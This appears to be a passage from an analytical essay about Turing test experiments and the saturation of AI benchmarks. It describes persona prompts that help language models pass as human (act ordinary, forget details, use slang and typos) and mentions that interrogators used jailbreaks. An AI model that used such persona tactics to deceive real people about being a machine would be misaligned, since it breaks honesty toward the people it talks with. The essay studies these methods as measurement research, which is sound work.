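The scores did not reflect the systems' intelligence. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, although it could solve problems that ELIZA could not represent. It did far better than ELIZA when given a persona, which was a few paragraphs of instructions that did not make it more intelligent. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for a modern AI. This is almost the reverse of the old ELIZA effect, in which people saw understanding in the program's replies. These interrogators thought a machine would have given better replies.

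Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a person, or departs from their idea of a machine. They argue that simple tricks are not enough to pass, because a machine must look more human than half of the real people it is compared with, but I doubt that this follows.

A judge who takes typos as a sign of a human will prefer a machine that always makes them to a person who sometimes doesn't. The machine must also hold a coherent conversation, which ELIZA can't do, so fluency was necessary even if judges based many of their verdicts on style.

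Another doubt arises because people wrote the persona. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. A study in Finland has since weakened this point. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to ChatGPT and had it write the instructions for the machine witness. It recommended seeming ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful, forgetting details, and avoiding lists and constant friendly agreement.

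### The same test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected the machine to fail because language models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Their 36 participants each acted as judge and human witness at the same time, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. Judges sent each question to both witnesses, compared the answers and could continue as long as they liked. Games took 30 to 100 minutes.

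The final verdicts were correct in 17 games (47%), wrong in 16 (44%) and undecided in 3. The machine passed by the standard the team had registered in advance, but 33 decided games are too few to establish that judges could only guess. A true accuracy between about 35% and 68% would fit the result, and the top of that range is close to what players achieved in Human or Not.

After each exchange, judges said which witness seemed human and why. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, and mistook the machine's answer for the person's. The machine had said, in casual Finnish with a comma missing, not to worry so much about what people think. The person had recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at eighteen.

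Judges did better when they drew on what they knew of language models' abilities and limits, but there were only 24 such exchanges, so the improvement may be due to chance. Segersven and Henttonen note that in earlier imitation games between people, language was consistently the best clue that someone was an outsider, so judges who relied on it here were using a method that works on people. The machine's instructions also included the length of the human's answer, so judges couldn't use length as a clue.

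### A stricter test caught the machine

Temtsin and colleagues argue that earlier studies claimed a pass only because they departed from Turing's instructions. Turing never set a time limit for the game itself, and he compared the machine's success with a man's success at imitating a woman. The team therefore ran 37 games with a machine and 37 with a man imitating a woman, all without a time limit, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They kept computer science and philosophy students out of the machine games so that the interrogators would not be experts.

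Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (97%), an advantage of 0.47. In the games between a man and a woman, they were right in 16 of 37 (43%), not significantly different from guessing. To pass, the machine had to fool interrogators as often as the men did, and it clearly failed.

The choice of standard cannot explain why this result differs from Jones and Bergen's. Interrogators did about as well as chance against the men, so Temtsin and colleagues accept that 50% can replace the man-woman game as the pass mark in future. GPT-4.5 with a persona would pass under either standard.

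Time does not seem to be a better explanation, although the machine games lasted about 14 minutes on average and Temtsin and colleagues blame the usual five-minute limit for stopping interrogators too soon. They found no significant link between a game's length and the interrogator's accuracy. This is weak evidence by itself, because interrogators chose when to stop, and those who spotted the machine early had no reason to continue. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games are better evidence, since nobody could stop early, and GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 still passed. The Finnish games lasted longer than those in either study.

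That leaves the model, the prompt and the judges. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Jones and Bergen mention two three-party studies of older models in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. The prompt probably mattered too. Temtsin and colleagues told their model to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors, while Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. Jones and Bergen assigned machines to games at random, so GPT-4.5's rise from 36% without the persona to 73% with it is good evidence that the persona made the difference.

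An earlier experiment had a similar result. In the two-party games of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4 played a terse young person who used slang and made spelling errors. Interrogators judged it human 54% of the time and judged real people human 67% of the time, an advantage of only about 0.07. Temtsin and colleagues object that this persona resembles Eugene Goostman's and that GPT-4 may have passed by social engineering. The objection is fair if the test is supposed to measure thinking, but not if it is supposed to measure whether people can recognise a machine that is trying to deceive them, because a well-chosen persona is part of the deception.

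The judges in New Zealand may also have been more careful. They came to a supervised room, practised with the software and played a single game, whereas Prolific workers played several online. They were also from the same university as the human witness, while the model had only a one-line instruction to be a student there. Knowing the person can matter a great deal. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study in which systems that imitated a particular person did far better against strangers than against that person's acquaintances. But the San Diego undergraduates also had shared knowledge to draw on, and GPT-4.5 still fooled them.

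Temtsin and colleagues' interrogators therefore most likely did so well because the model was older and its prompt was formal, though careful judging is a plausible third reason. To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat the New Zealand procedure with a newer model and an informal persona. Jones and Bergen gave their interrogators no feedback between rounds, so even someone who played four times never found out which clues had misled them. They suggest testing whether practice with feedback, or a reward for correct verdicts, would make people better judges.

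## What does an expert interrogator add?

Lay interrogators mostly make small talk, whereas someone who knows how machines fail could ask harder questions and follow up on any answer that looked odd. Developers can prepare for a list of questions much more easily than for such an interrogator.

### The machine that stored every conversation

The extreme form of preparation is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each remark, searching for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine would respond sensibly to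 anything for an hour, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that about 10³⁰ of these strings are grammatical sentences, and assumes that 10¹⁵ of those make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the sentences, that machine still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

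A single question needs far less storage. At 100 bytes each, replies to 10¹⁵ opening sentences would take up 100 petabytes, which a large technology company could store. Replies to every possible second question would take up 10¹⁵ times as much. On a smaller scale, a fixed list of ten questions needs ten stored replies, but if the interrogator chooses each question from ten possibilities that depend on the conversation so far, the machine needs about 11 billion.

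A secret list of questions would defeat Block's machine too, since nobody can store answers to questions they haven't foreseen. But the list stops being secret once someone uses it, whereas an interrogator can ask something new every time. The numbers are also no argument against machines that work out their replies. Language models can answer questions that appear nowhere in their training data, so an interrogator who avoids stored answers has ruled out memorisation, but the model may still have learned from that data how to answer.

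### One line of questioning

Suppose an interrogator asks about the heaviest thing the witness has carried lately. The witness says they carried a washing machine up three flights of stairs with their sister. The interrogator asks who was at the bottom, and the witness replies, "me, obviously, she just steered". The interrogator then asks which end the witness should take to get the lighter job if the two of them ever have to carry it back down.

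The lower person bears more of the weight going up or down, so the right answer is the top. If the witness chooses the bottom because "gravity does the work on the way down", that proves little by itself, since many people would make the same mistake. The interrogator therefore asks what would happen if the sister let go. A person who had just carried the machine would probably picture it sliding towards them and change their answer. A witness who still recommended the bottom would look much more suspicious.

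If the same questions were put in a fixed order to a witness whose heaviest load was a bag of compost, "Who was at the bottom?" would make no sense, and a person and a machine would both ask what the interrogator meant. To make the list work for everyone, its author has to supply the story: "Two people carry a washing machine downstairs. Who bears more of the weight?" This is a physics question with an answer key, and developers can train a model on thousands of variants. It also no longer tests whether the witness understands a story the witness told.

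A good language model might answer every question in the adaptive version correctly, but it would have to work out the answers from its own earlier replies. But experts can become predictable. If the same interrogator asks about stairs in every game, developers who read the transcripts will prepare their machines for questions about them.

### What a few conversations can prove

An interrogator can try only a tiny fraction of possible conversations, so a machine might pass by luck. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) uses an analogy from computer science to explain why this need not matter much. In an interactive proof, a verifier repeatedly gives a prover challenges, which the prover could keep meeting only if a certain claim were true.

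For example, a prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, rather than one network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly chooses one, shuffles its dots, shows the prover the result, and asks which network it was. If the networks differ, a prover who can tell them apart will always be right. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The method works only if the prover can't predict the verifier's choices.

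Shieber treats the interrogator as the verifier and the witness as the prover. The claim is that the witness can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. He suggests counting a witness as having this ability if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, and accepting the claim if it does so in more than three quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random. The probability of wrongly accepting a witness that lacks the ability is then less than

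e^(−*k*/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber offers this as an analogy, not a formal proof about the Turing test.

He also calculates how soon Block's machine would run out of space. By a generous estimate, the universe could hold 10²⁰⁰ bits of information. The storage needed to prepare for every conversation grows exponentially with its length, and English carries about one bit of information per character, so the space would run out at about 670 characters, or 140 words. People speak that many words in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, about 800 words would be enough to expose the machine.

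Block had anticipated this objection. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, so his machine only had to be logically possible, not physically possible. Shieber concedes the logical point but argues that it makes no practical difference. He claims only that Block's example gives little reason to doubt that every machine that passes is intelligent, not that he has shown this to be true. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even the logical argument, on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

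Block's more practical suggestion is a hybrid machine with a modest store of conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so the hybrid wouldn't have to be sensible all the time. Determined questioning is a good defence against such a machine, and Block remarks that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities.

Shieber's formula assumes random conversations, but a skilled interrogator chooses them deliberately. If a machine fails in 1% of conversations, an interrogator who holds 50 random ones will miss the weakness about 60% of the time. An interrogator whose hunches lead to the weakness half the time would miss it in five conversations only 3% of the time. Shieber mentions in a note that choosing new tests in the light of earlier ones can, in theory, reduce errors dramatically. But an interrogator who hunts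 for failures no longer measures how common they are.

### Questions about a human life

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) proposed questions that reveal unconscious associations between ideas. He called them "subcognitive" and expected them to expose any machine without human experience. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". The day before the test, the interrogator measures such effects in a group of people from the same culture as the human witness. Both witnesses then do the same task, and the interrogator picks as human the one whose times are closer to the group's average.

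French's interrogator can avoid the objection that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence by asking for ratings instead. The interrogator could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how well a grand piano would serve as a wheelbarrow. French might give dry leaves 4 out of 10 as a hiding place, because people remember that children hide in piles of them, though no definition of dry leaves mentions hiding. He argues that nobody could ban such questions fairly, because ordinary questions rely on the same associations and there is no clear line between them.

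In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied to French with the search-engine program that rated "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear. He looked for words beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "bear" on web pages that also mentioned "teddy". He found them on 421 of 508,833 pages, presumably because many teddy bears are called Fluffy. Equivalent searches found 4 of 21,682 pages for an accountant in a film and 1 of 12,216 for a glamorous actress. He converted these rates into ratings from 1 to 10. To avoid adjusting the method until it worked, he fixed it in advance and allowed himself one attempt per question.

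This is weaker evidence than it seems. Turney's method always converts the highest rate to 10 and the lowest to 1, and a random order of three names would match French's one time in six. French also thought Flugly was a perfect name for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film, but the program rated it 2 for that use. Still, Turney showed that text alone contains some of the associations French expected a machine to lack, and language models learn from text in much more sophisticated ways. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, questions about human experiences were among the least useful.

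Those interrogators judged the answers by eye, while French's method combines up to a hundred ratings and might reveal differences too small to notice in one answer. But his scoring rule favors the witness closest to the group's average, and one person's ratings will differ from that average because people have their own tastes. A machine that had learned the averages could come closer to them than any individual, and French's interrogator would pick it as the human. A careful interrogator would also have to check whether a witness was too typical.

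### Live interrogators and readers of transcripts

An interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the challenges. Shieber points out that someone who reads a transcript can't tell whether the interrogator chose questions freely or kept to topics the machine was known to handle well. Even a displaced judge who trusts the interrogator is limited to the questions the interrogator asked.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse judges do when they read transcripts instead of asking the questions. They took 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, half of them with human witnesses, and had 109 psychology students read 50 each. The live interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, while the students were right 48.6% of the time, slightly below chance. The live interrogators had judged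 the best version of GPT-4 human in 50.9% of its games. The students judged it human 78% of the time, but judged real people human only 58.2% of the time. Two later passages in the paper give 58.2% as the students' overall accuracy, which is probably a slip, but even that is lower than the live interrogators' accuracy.

The groups also differed in other ways. Jones and Bergen recruited the live interrogators through social media, whereas the students took part for course credit and may have rushed through their 50 transcripts. However, the students recognised ELIZA and real people about as well as the live interrogators had, and did worse only on language models. If rushing were the main explanation, they should have done worse on every kind of witness. Zhang and colleagues' live judges also did much better than people who judged recorded conversations, although GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies partly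 revealed that it was an AI.

Students did worse on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suspect this was because the original interrogators could stop as soon as they felt sure, so the short transcripts contained the clearest evidence. A live interrogator can also notice how long a reply takes, which a transcript doesn't show.

Asking questions doesn't always work better than analyzing a transcript statistically. Rathi and colleagues tried a measure called curvature, which compares the probability of a message with that of slightly altered versions. It classified 69% of the transcripts correctly, more than the live interrogators did. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on those same transcripts, so the measure would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

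The evidence that expertise helps is less clear. The students' accuracy had no significant relation to how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots, and Jones and Bergen found no consistent relation among live interrogators either. However, Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out the machine's answer.

Self-reported knowledge is a poor measure of skill at exposing machines, and few psychology students are likely to have done research on language models. The students also couldn't ask questions, so they couldn't use the main advantage an expert is supposed to have. They got better as they went along, even though nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. Many began by looking for formal language or good grammar and later became suspicious of forced slang. This suggests that people can learn to judge better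 through practice, even if reading about language models helps them little.

### Two tests with determined interrogators

The best-known plan for a demanding test is a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text message. One candidate is a computer, and the other three are people, whom the rules call "foils". Each interview lasts two hours, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews.

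To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils. All candidates may invent a life story, so a judge can't expose the computer merely by showing that it never had a childhood.

The rules don't require expert judges. A committee chooses the judges, with one member for each side and a third to take a middle position, so Kapor's side can press for people who know how machines fail. The judges must not use machine intelligence to enhance their own, which seems to rule out consulting a detector such as GPTZero. The committee's main task is to prevent cheating. Block describes someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. A computer could similarly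 forward the judges' questions to a person in secret, and even expert questions wouldn't reliably expose this.

With only three verdicts per trial, chance has a large effect on the result. If each judge has a 70% chance of recognising the computer, at least two of the three will call it human in about 22% of trials. A full session has at least three trials, and the general rules don't say how to combine their results. Over three trials, the computer would convince at least two judges in at least one trial 52% of the time, but in all three only 1% of the time. How the committee combines the trials could matter more than which judges it chooses.

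*When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus about a test that explicitly requires experts. "Long" means that the machine and the judges communicate for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that every judge and every human witness has an expert understanding of current AI and its weaknesses. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to expose the machine and the human witnesses do their best to prove that they are human. This last requirement could matter a great deal, because GPT-4.5 with a persona beat human witnesses who had no such instructions on how to seem human, and experts would know what is hard for a machine to imitate.

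The pass mark is less strict than the choice of judges. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, the machine passes if at least half of the judges name a person as the likeliest machine. A judge who guessed would identify the machine one time in six. If 45% of the judges identified it, that would be almost three times the rate expected from guessing, and the machine would still pass.

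In October 2025, the median forecast for the first pass was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Two months earlier, Metaculus had given a median of 10 March 2029 and a similar range, with the ends labelled as quartiles. Forecasters therefore saw about a one in four chance of a pass before that range began. They were more confident about Kurzweil's bet. In Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 525 Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass the bet's test before 2030. They may have expected easier judges, but scheduling may also have mattered, because the bet has a final session planned for 2029 and nobody has to organise an informed adversarial test.

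### How many verdicts are enough?

If experts are more accurate, a study needs fewer of them. Suppose an interrogator has to choose between a machine and a person and is right with probability *p*, a distinguishing advantage of *d*. The number of independent verdicts needed to tell that accuracy from guessing is approximately

*n* = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / *d*)².

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% significance level, so guessing would produce a significant result no more than about 5% of the time. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the advantage if it exists.

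| Interrogators' true accuracy | Distinguishing advantage | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 8 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 37 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 153 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 617 |

At least 24 of 37 verdicts have to be right. One verdict from an expert with 70% accuracy therefore provides about as much evidence as four from lay people with 60% accuracy. Long interviews can cancel this advantage. Each three-party game involves two people, so 37 two-hour games take 148 hours of people's time, while 153 five-minute games take about 26. The short games are therefore more efficient for detecting a machine that lay people recognise 60% of the time. Experts are worth the extra time when lay people can't detect the machine at all, because collecting more lay guesses won't help.

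The bet's format requires even more time. Each trial takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 of the foils' to produce three verdicts on the computer, so 37 verdicts would take 13 trials and 546 hours. A non-significant result also wouldn't prove that the machine had passed. If the interrogators' true accuracy were 60%, a study with 37 verdicts would fail to reach significance about two thirds of the time.

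The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent. Thirty-seven verdicts from one expert would mainly measure that expert's skill, and a colleague who asks different questions might do much better or worse. This makes it hard to compare two machines that faced different experts. A study could have the same panel question both machines in random order, along with a control such as ELIZA, but every reuse of the panel gives developers more transcripts to prepare from.

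### Not human, or not intelligent?

French believed that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he thought the test almost useless for measuring intelligence. He imagined philosophers on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They certify that a machine can fly only if no experiment lets them distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats would all fail. French's own ratings questions would similarly expose a highly intelligent machine that lacked ordinary human experiences, such as hiding in a pile of leaves. French (2000) later concluded that the test was already too hard, and too centred on human beings, to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence.

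Better interrogators make this problem worse. The random letters and jailbreaks that the most successful interrogators used in Jones and Bergen's games can reveal a language model without showing that it fails to understand anything. One solution would be to ask judges whether each witness is as intelligent as an average person, instead of which one is human. Block considered this but thought judges might still dismiss an intelligent machine because its style of thought seemed mechanical. He also objected that defining intelligence by people's judgments of intelligence was circular.

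A demanding interrogator therefore makes a pass more informative and a failure less informative. Suppose experts pass 1% of unintelligent machines and 10% of machines that are intelligent but not very humanlike. A pass multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by ten, while a failure lowers them by about 9%. If lay interrogators pass 40% and 50% of these machines respectively, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.25 and a failure lowers them by about 17%.

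A failure counts against a machine's intelligence only if the interrogator shows what the machine misunderstood. Insisting that gravity helps the person underneath a washing machine would be some evidence of a misunderstanding, particularly if the machine repeated the mistake in new situations. An odd reply to a string of random letters would not be evidence that the machine had misunderstood anything.

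## What does a saturated benchmark still tell us about general intelligence?

The questions in a fixed benchmark are directly about its subject, so a wrong answer is usually evidence that a machine doesn't understand that subject. Right answers become less informative once the benchmark is saturated, because the leading models' scores hardly change as the models improve.

### Why a ceiling hides differences

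The Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse exams, shows how this happens. In its simplest form, every question is equally difficult, and a test-taker whose ability exceeds that difficulty by *x* units answers correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

| Ability above the difficulty of the questions | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |

A gain of two units raises the score from 50% to 88% in the middle of the scale, but only from 95% to 99% near the top. About 20 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the first gain at the usual 5% significance level, while the second requires nearly 250 questions for the same chance.

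Many of the hardest benchmarks have far fewer questions than that. On a test of 41 problems, one mistake gives a score of 97.6%, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99.9%, a range of more than five units of ability. A score near 50% on the same test would narrow the range to about 1.3 units. Real tests cover a wider range of abilities by mixing easy and hard questions, but a fixed test can't separate systems that all find its hardest question easy.

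### How common is saturation?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect.

To measure this, they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divided it by the random error expected in that gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is

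*S* = e^(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 when the gap between them is much larger than the error. The team counts an index of 0.7 or more as high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how the team calculated the random error. To stop a few very large tests from dominating the results, they treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90% on 400 questions. The index is then 0.70, on the border of high saturation. If all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.0007, and the test would easily separate the two models. When the team counted every question in all 60 benchmarks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking of the benchmarks was much the same. Comparisons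 between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the figure of nearly half.

The index also measures how close the best models' scores are to each other, not to a perfect score, so five models tied at 30% would get an index of 1. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation because better models' scores might spread out again, but they admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

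Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In an analysis of all the features together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with larger tests less saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because the same scores of 95% and 90% would give an index of 0.16 instead of 0.70 if the test had 10,000 questions.

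Hiding the questions made no measurable difference to saturation, and the team warns benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. Tests that asked for free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and those groups were large enough for a fair comparison.

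Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the team can't be sure that expertise made the difference, because the benchmarks written by paid online workers were older on average. Some expert-written benchmarks, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, still separated the best models after years of use, though OpenAI has since claimed to saturate the newest ARC-AGI test.

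None of this explains why a particular benchmark became saturated. Models may have learned the ability it was meant to test, they may have seen the answers, or faulty questions may have capped every model's score at the same level. Two well-documented cases show how to tell these explanations apart.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The hardest are in Tier 4 and can take specialists weeks to solve. A computer can check every answer, which is usually a number or a formula. Epoch has published two of the problems as samples and tests models on the rest, which remain unpublished.

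| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original, 48 problems | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original, 48 problems | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original, 48 problems | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected, 41 problems | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected, 41 problems | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected, 41 problems | 97.6% |

The first score is from the July 2025 launch, when no model did better, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, or 40 of 41 problems. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem no model had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

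Faulty questions explain part of the rise, because a model could solve one correctly and still lose the point until Epoch AI corrected or removed it. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the full review, a month later, found errors in 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

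Epoch's corrections could account for most of the jump in score between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 original problems. If it had also been right about all 12 that Epoch later corrected, it would have scored 30 out of 41 on the new version, or 73%, which is almost what GPT-5.5 scored. The corrections can't explain the later rise from 75% to 97.6%, because both scores are on the corrected problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* judged in October 2025 that the models of the time would never get beyond 70%, however many attempts they had, but part of that limit was probably due to errors in the questions.

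Contamination is a reasonable suspicion, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and that Epoch withheld the other 20. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised solutions, it should have done better on the 28, but it solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 it could not have seen. On the easier tiers it did better on the problems OpenAI had, 52% to 42%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* is similarly reassuring, since Anthropic, which made Fable 5, had no such access.

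The best evidence of real ability comes from unsolved problems, which have no answer to memorise. OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had settled ten open problems and written the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi points out that a valid Lean proof may not prove what its author claims, but adds that the results looked good so far. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success.

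Most of the rise on Tier 4 therefore seems to be real progress in mathematics. But the score doesn't show how much mathematics the models still can't do. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave models 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved 3% of them.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

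SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model has to fix a bug, given a description of it and the code from before the original fix. Hidden tests, mostly written by the people who made that fix, check whether the new code works.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had serious faults, and in most of these the tests rejected correct repairs. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the task description.

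The audited tasks were not a random sample, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is much lower than 59.4%. But the 82 flawed tasks among the 138 audited make up 16% of the full set, so a model that wrote good code and had no inside knowledge could not expect to score much above 84%. The apparent slowdown around 81% may therefore have had little to do with the models. The audit also suggests that Epoch's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate was too low, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

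A model can still pass a faulty task if it has already learned the original fix. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning referred to a later release of the software, from which it had evidently learned about an option that the tests required but the task description omitted. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as scores had improved in the previous six months, although older models may have solved some of them too.

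To look for contamination more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its questions to their answers. This is adversarial judging by a machine, but it tests for memorization rather than whether the respondent is human. All three models reproduced details of some tasks that they could only have seen in training. Given only a task's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled the correct repair, including the line numbers. Because the interrogator knew the correct repairs and could have revealed parts of them, OpenAI had another model and then human reviewers check the clearest cases. The results don't show how much the models' exposure to the tasks raised their scores.

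OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only the sound tasks can score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 10 percentage points of its score came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs. Others leave out a requirement that a model might guess or remember. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, so a high score doesn't prove that the tasks are sound.

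The automated scoring in both benchmarks was fast and perfectly consistent, but checking whether it was correct took experienced programmers many hours. In the second audit, AI agents did part of this work. They flagged 200 tasks as broken, compared with 249 for the human reviewers, and were especially likely to miss tests that were too lenient.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to write questions that models would fail. Nearly 1,000 researchers contributed to its 2,500 questions, which range from the anatomy of birds to the translation of a Roman tombstone. Texas A&M's *Don't Panic* explains that the organisers tried each question on the leading models and discarded it if any of them got it right. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 40–50%. The best score is probably higher now, since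 developers have released several stronger models.

The very low starting scores are weaker evidence of a gap between machines and experts than they seem, because the organisers chose questions that machines failed. If a school kept only the questions that last year's best pupil got wrong, that pupil would score close to zero on the new exam. Selection also makes some early rise in scores likely. A model that answers a certain question correctly 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing it during selection, and may get it right later without having improved. This can't account for a rise to 40–50%, but it is a reason to pay more attention to recent scores than to how far they have risen.

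Each question has a single answer that a computer can check, so the exam mainly tests specialised knowledge and the reasoning needed to apply it. The paper that introduced it doesn't claim that it measures intelligence. A score of 100% would show that a model had an extraordinary amount of knowledge, but not whether it could run an excavation or infer that a grill that doesn't heat can't burn toast.

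### From a high score to general intelligence

General intelligence usually means an ability to deal with a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. To infer it from a high score, we have to assume that the score reflects ability at the questions in the test, that this ability extends to the rest of the subject, and that ability in the subject predicts ability at other kinds of tasks. Contamination and faulty questions undermine the first assumption, but the other two can fail even if the test has no flaws.

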